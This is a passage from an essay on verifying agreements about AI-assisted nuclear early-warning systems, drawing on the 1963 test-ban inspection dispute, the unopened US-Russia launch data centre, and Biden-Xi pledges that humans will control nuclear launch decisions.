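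The point about the inventory is sound, and it is the same problem of distinguishability. It applies less to a warning model, which has one purpose. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, citing smuggled chips and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted ones through cloud services. But export controls depend on tracking the same chips. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement has gaps and want it tightened, which would also make a treaty easier to verify.

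They also cite German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. By their account, other governments knew about the violations and did nothing. Coe and Vaynman add that both Britain and France thought the early inspections in Germany had worked. The case is good evidence that detection achieves little without a response, but weak evidence that rivals cannot detect cheating.

### Three inspections or seven

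In early 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. They asked for seven visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

The American figure was much higher at first. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces an early demand for 20 visits to the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors had picked among 100 events at random, their chances would have been as follows.

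| Visits a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events, so their chances would have been better than this. Even so, it was unclear whether seven visits were enough or three were too few. A Soviet leader who feared exposure might have found a 14% chance of being caught too high, and an American senator who expected cheating might have found a 31% chance of catching it far too low. Seismologists could estimate these odds, but not how much risk either government should accept.

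Politics influenced the proposed number of inspections more than seismology did. The American demand fell from as many as 20 to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Khrushchev made his offer partly because of a misunderstanding, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. After two informal talks held without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

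Some participants saw five inspections as the natural compromise, and President Kennedy was privately willing to consider it. But according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, neither leader apparently felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, while Khrushchev told visitors that he had used up his influence with colleagues by offering three.

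Besides the number of visits, the two sides disputed the number of automatic seismic stations. The Soviet Union offered to host three, and the United States wanted eight to ten. They also had not agreed on how a visit would work. Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

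In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance, and left underground testing legal. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one. Comparing the two risks seems right, because a government that considers only whether a rival could cheat will reject every treaty.

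Rivals would face the same choice over a warning system. To be 95% confident that it gives a false alarm less than once in ten years, they would need to watch it for 30 years without one. Ten years without one would give them only about 63% confidence. The governments would have to decide whether that was enough, and their domestic opponents could always demand more. Daley suggests that joint tests before formal negotiations, with agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, would make it harder to change the standard later.

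### Sharing launch data instead of a model

The United States and Russia once planned to exchange what their warning systems detected without revealing how. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the idea in September 1998. Over the new year of 2000, when people feared that old software would misread the date, 18 Russian officers worked beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado. The Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings* calls the experiment a success for both sides. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow.

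The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, comes close to Daley's demand. For each ballistic missile launch it detected, a side would report the time, general class of missile, launch area, direction, and expected area and time of impact. It would send processed results, in near real time if possible, without specifying which satellite or radar had supplied them. The reports would cover each other's missiles, space rockets, and launches by other countries that could cause confusion.

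Such a launch had caused an alarm in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar and at first looked like a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crews had not received the message. American data on the rocket's course might have helped Russia identify it sooner.

The centre never opened. The agreement barred construction until the two sides had settled who would pay for any damage, and disputes over liability and taxes held up the work before relations worsened. Those obstacles had little to do with radar secrets, so the failure is weak evidence that rivals cannot share warning data. It does show that legal and financial disputes can block a project even after rivals have agreed to share such data.

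Even if such a centre opened today, a state that was attacking would not report its own missiles, so the absence of a report would not reassure the other side in a crisis. The exchange would be more useful for launches by third countries and for building a record in peacetime. Each side could compare the other's reports of routine tests and space launches with its own data, and after 100 matches it would have some reason to trust the next report. But the record would also expose blind spots, since each side would see if the other kept missing launches from a particular stretch of ocean.

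Rivals could exchange the same kind of output from their AI models while keeping the models secret. If an American model flagged a launch, the officers on duty could compare the time, place and direction with the Russian model's report. They could check whether two systems with different sensors agreed without having to trust the Russian model.

Rivals could share recordings of harmless events, such as meteors or gas fires, that once triggered false alarms in their systems, after removing details that identify the sensor. Each side could then test its own model on the other's recordings in private. Neither would have to prove anything to the other, because each would have its own reason to fix the faults it found.

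A bolder version would use a data centre that both sides had verified, as Harack and colleagues propose. The owner's model would run there on the shared recordings, and only the number of false alarms would be released. The two sides would have to agree on a fixed set of recordings in advance. Otherwise a rival could submit 1,000 versions of one planned attack and learn from the total whether the model would detect it. The owner would also have to prove, for example by recomputing outputs, that the same model was deployed at home.

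### Promises that humans will decide

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. These are political statements with no means of verification. Fujimoto and Benz think each country should want its adversaries to keep the promise, because a system that pursues military aims without human compassion could be more dangerous than the people it replaced.

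Inspectors could check parts of a state's launch procedure. For example, the state might show them that a launch order needs two officers to turn keys that no computer can turn. Arms control is best at verifying physical facts like this. But inspectors would see the equipment at only one site on one day, so they could not rule out a second route for the order elsewhere. The visit would also reveal secrets. If a rival learned that the launch decision takes eight minutes, it could look for a way to strike in less time.

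The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to act before it sent the orders. The outside world learned how it worked only after the Cold War, mainly from people who had been involved with it. This fits the view of Baker and colleagues that insiders can provide evidence where instruments cannot, although the evidence came too late to reassure anyone.

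Even a guaranteed human presence would not ensure human judgment. An officer with two minutes to decide and a screen showing an attack with 99% confidence may press the button without exercising any judgment. Stanislav Petrov did exercise it in 1983, when he doubted a Soviet computer's warning of an attack. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an AI system in charge of such weapons could allow that kind of disobedience, and suggest that if it could not, states should perhaps not build it.

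A state could test its officers by slipping false warnings into exercises and counting how many they reject. If they rejected 20 out of 20, the true rate at which they accept false warnings could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. They might also behave differently in an exercise than when they believed the missiles were real. A rival given the results would have to trust that the state had not left out any failures.

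The promise may need less verification than a limit on missiles because a state gains less by breaking it. Most governments have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. In the example from Coe and Vaynman's model, reducing the gain from cheating from 60 to 10 would eliminate the temptation, and the deal would hold without monitoring. The gain is larger for a state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack, since an automatic response would still work after their deaths. That state would also have the strongest reason to keep inspectors away from its command posts.
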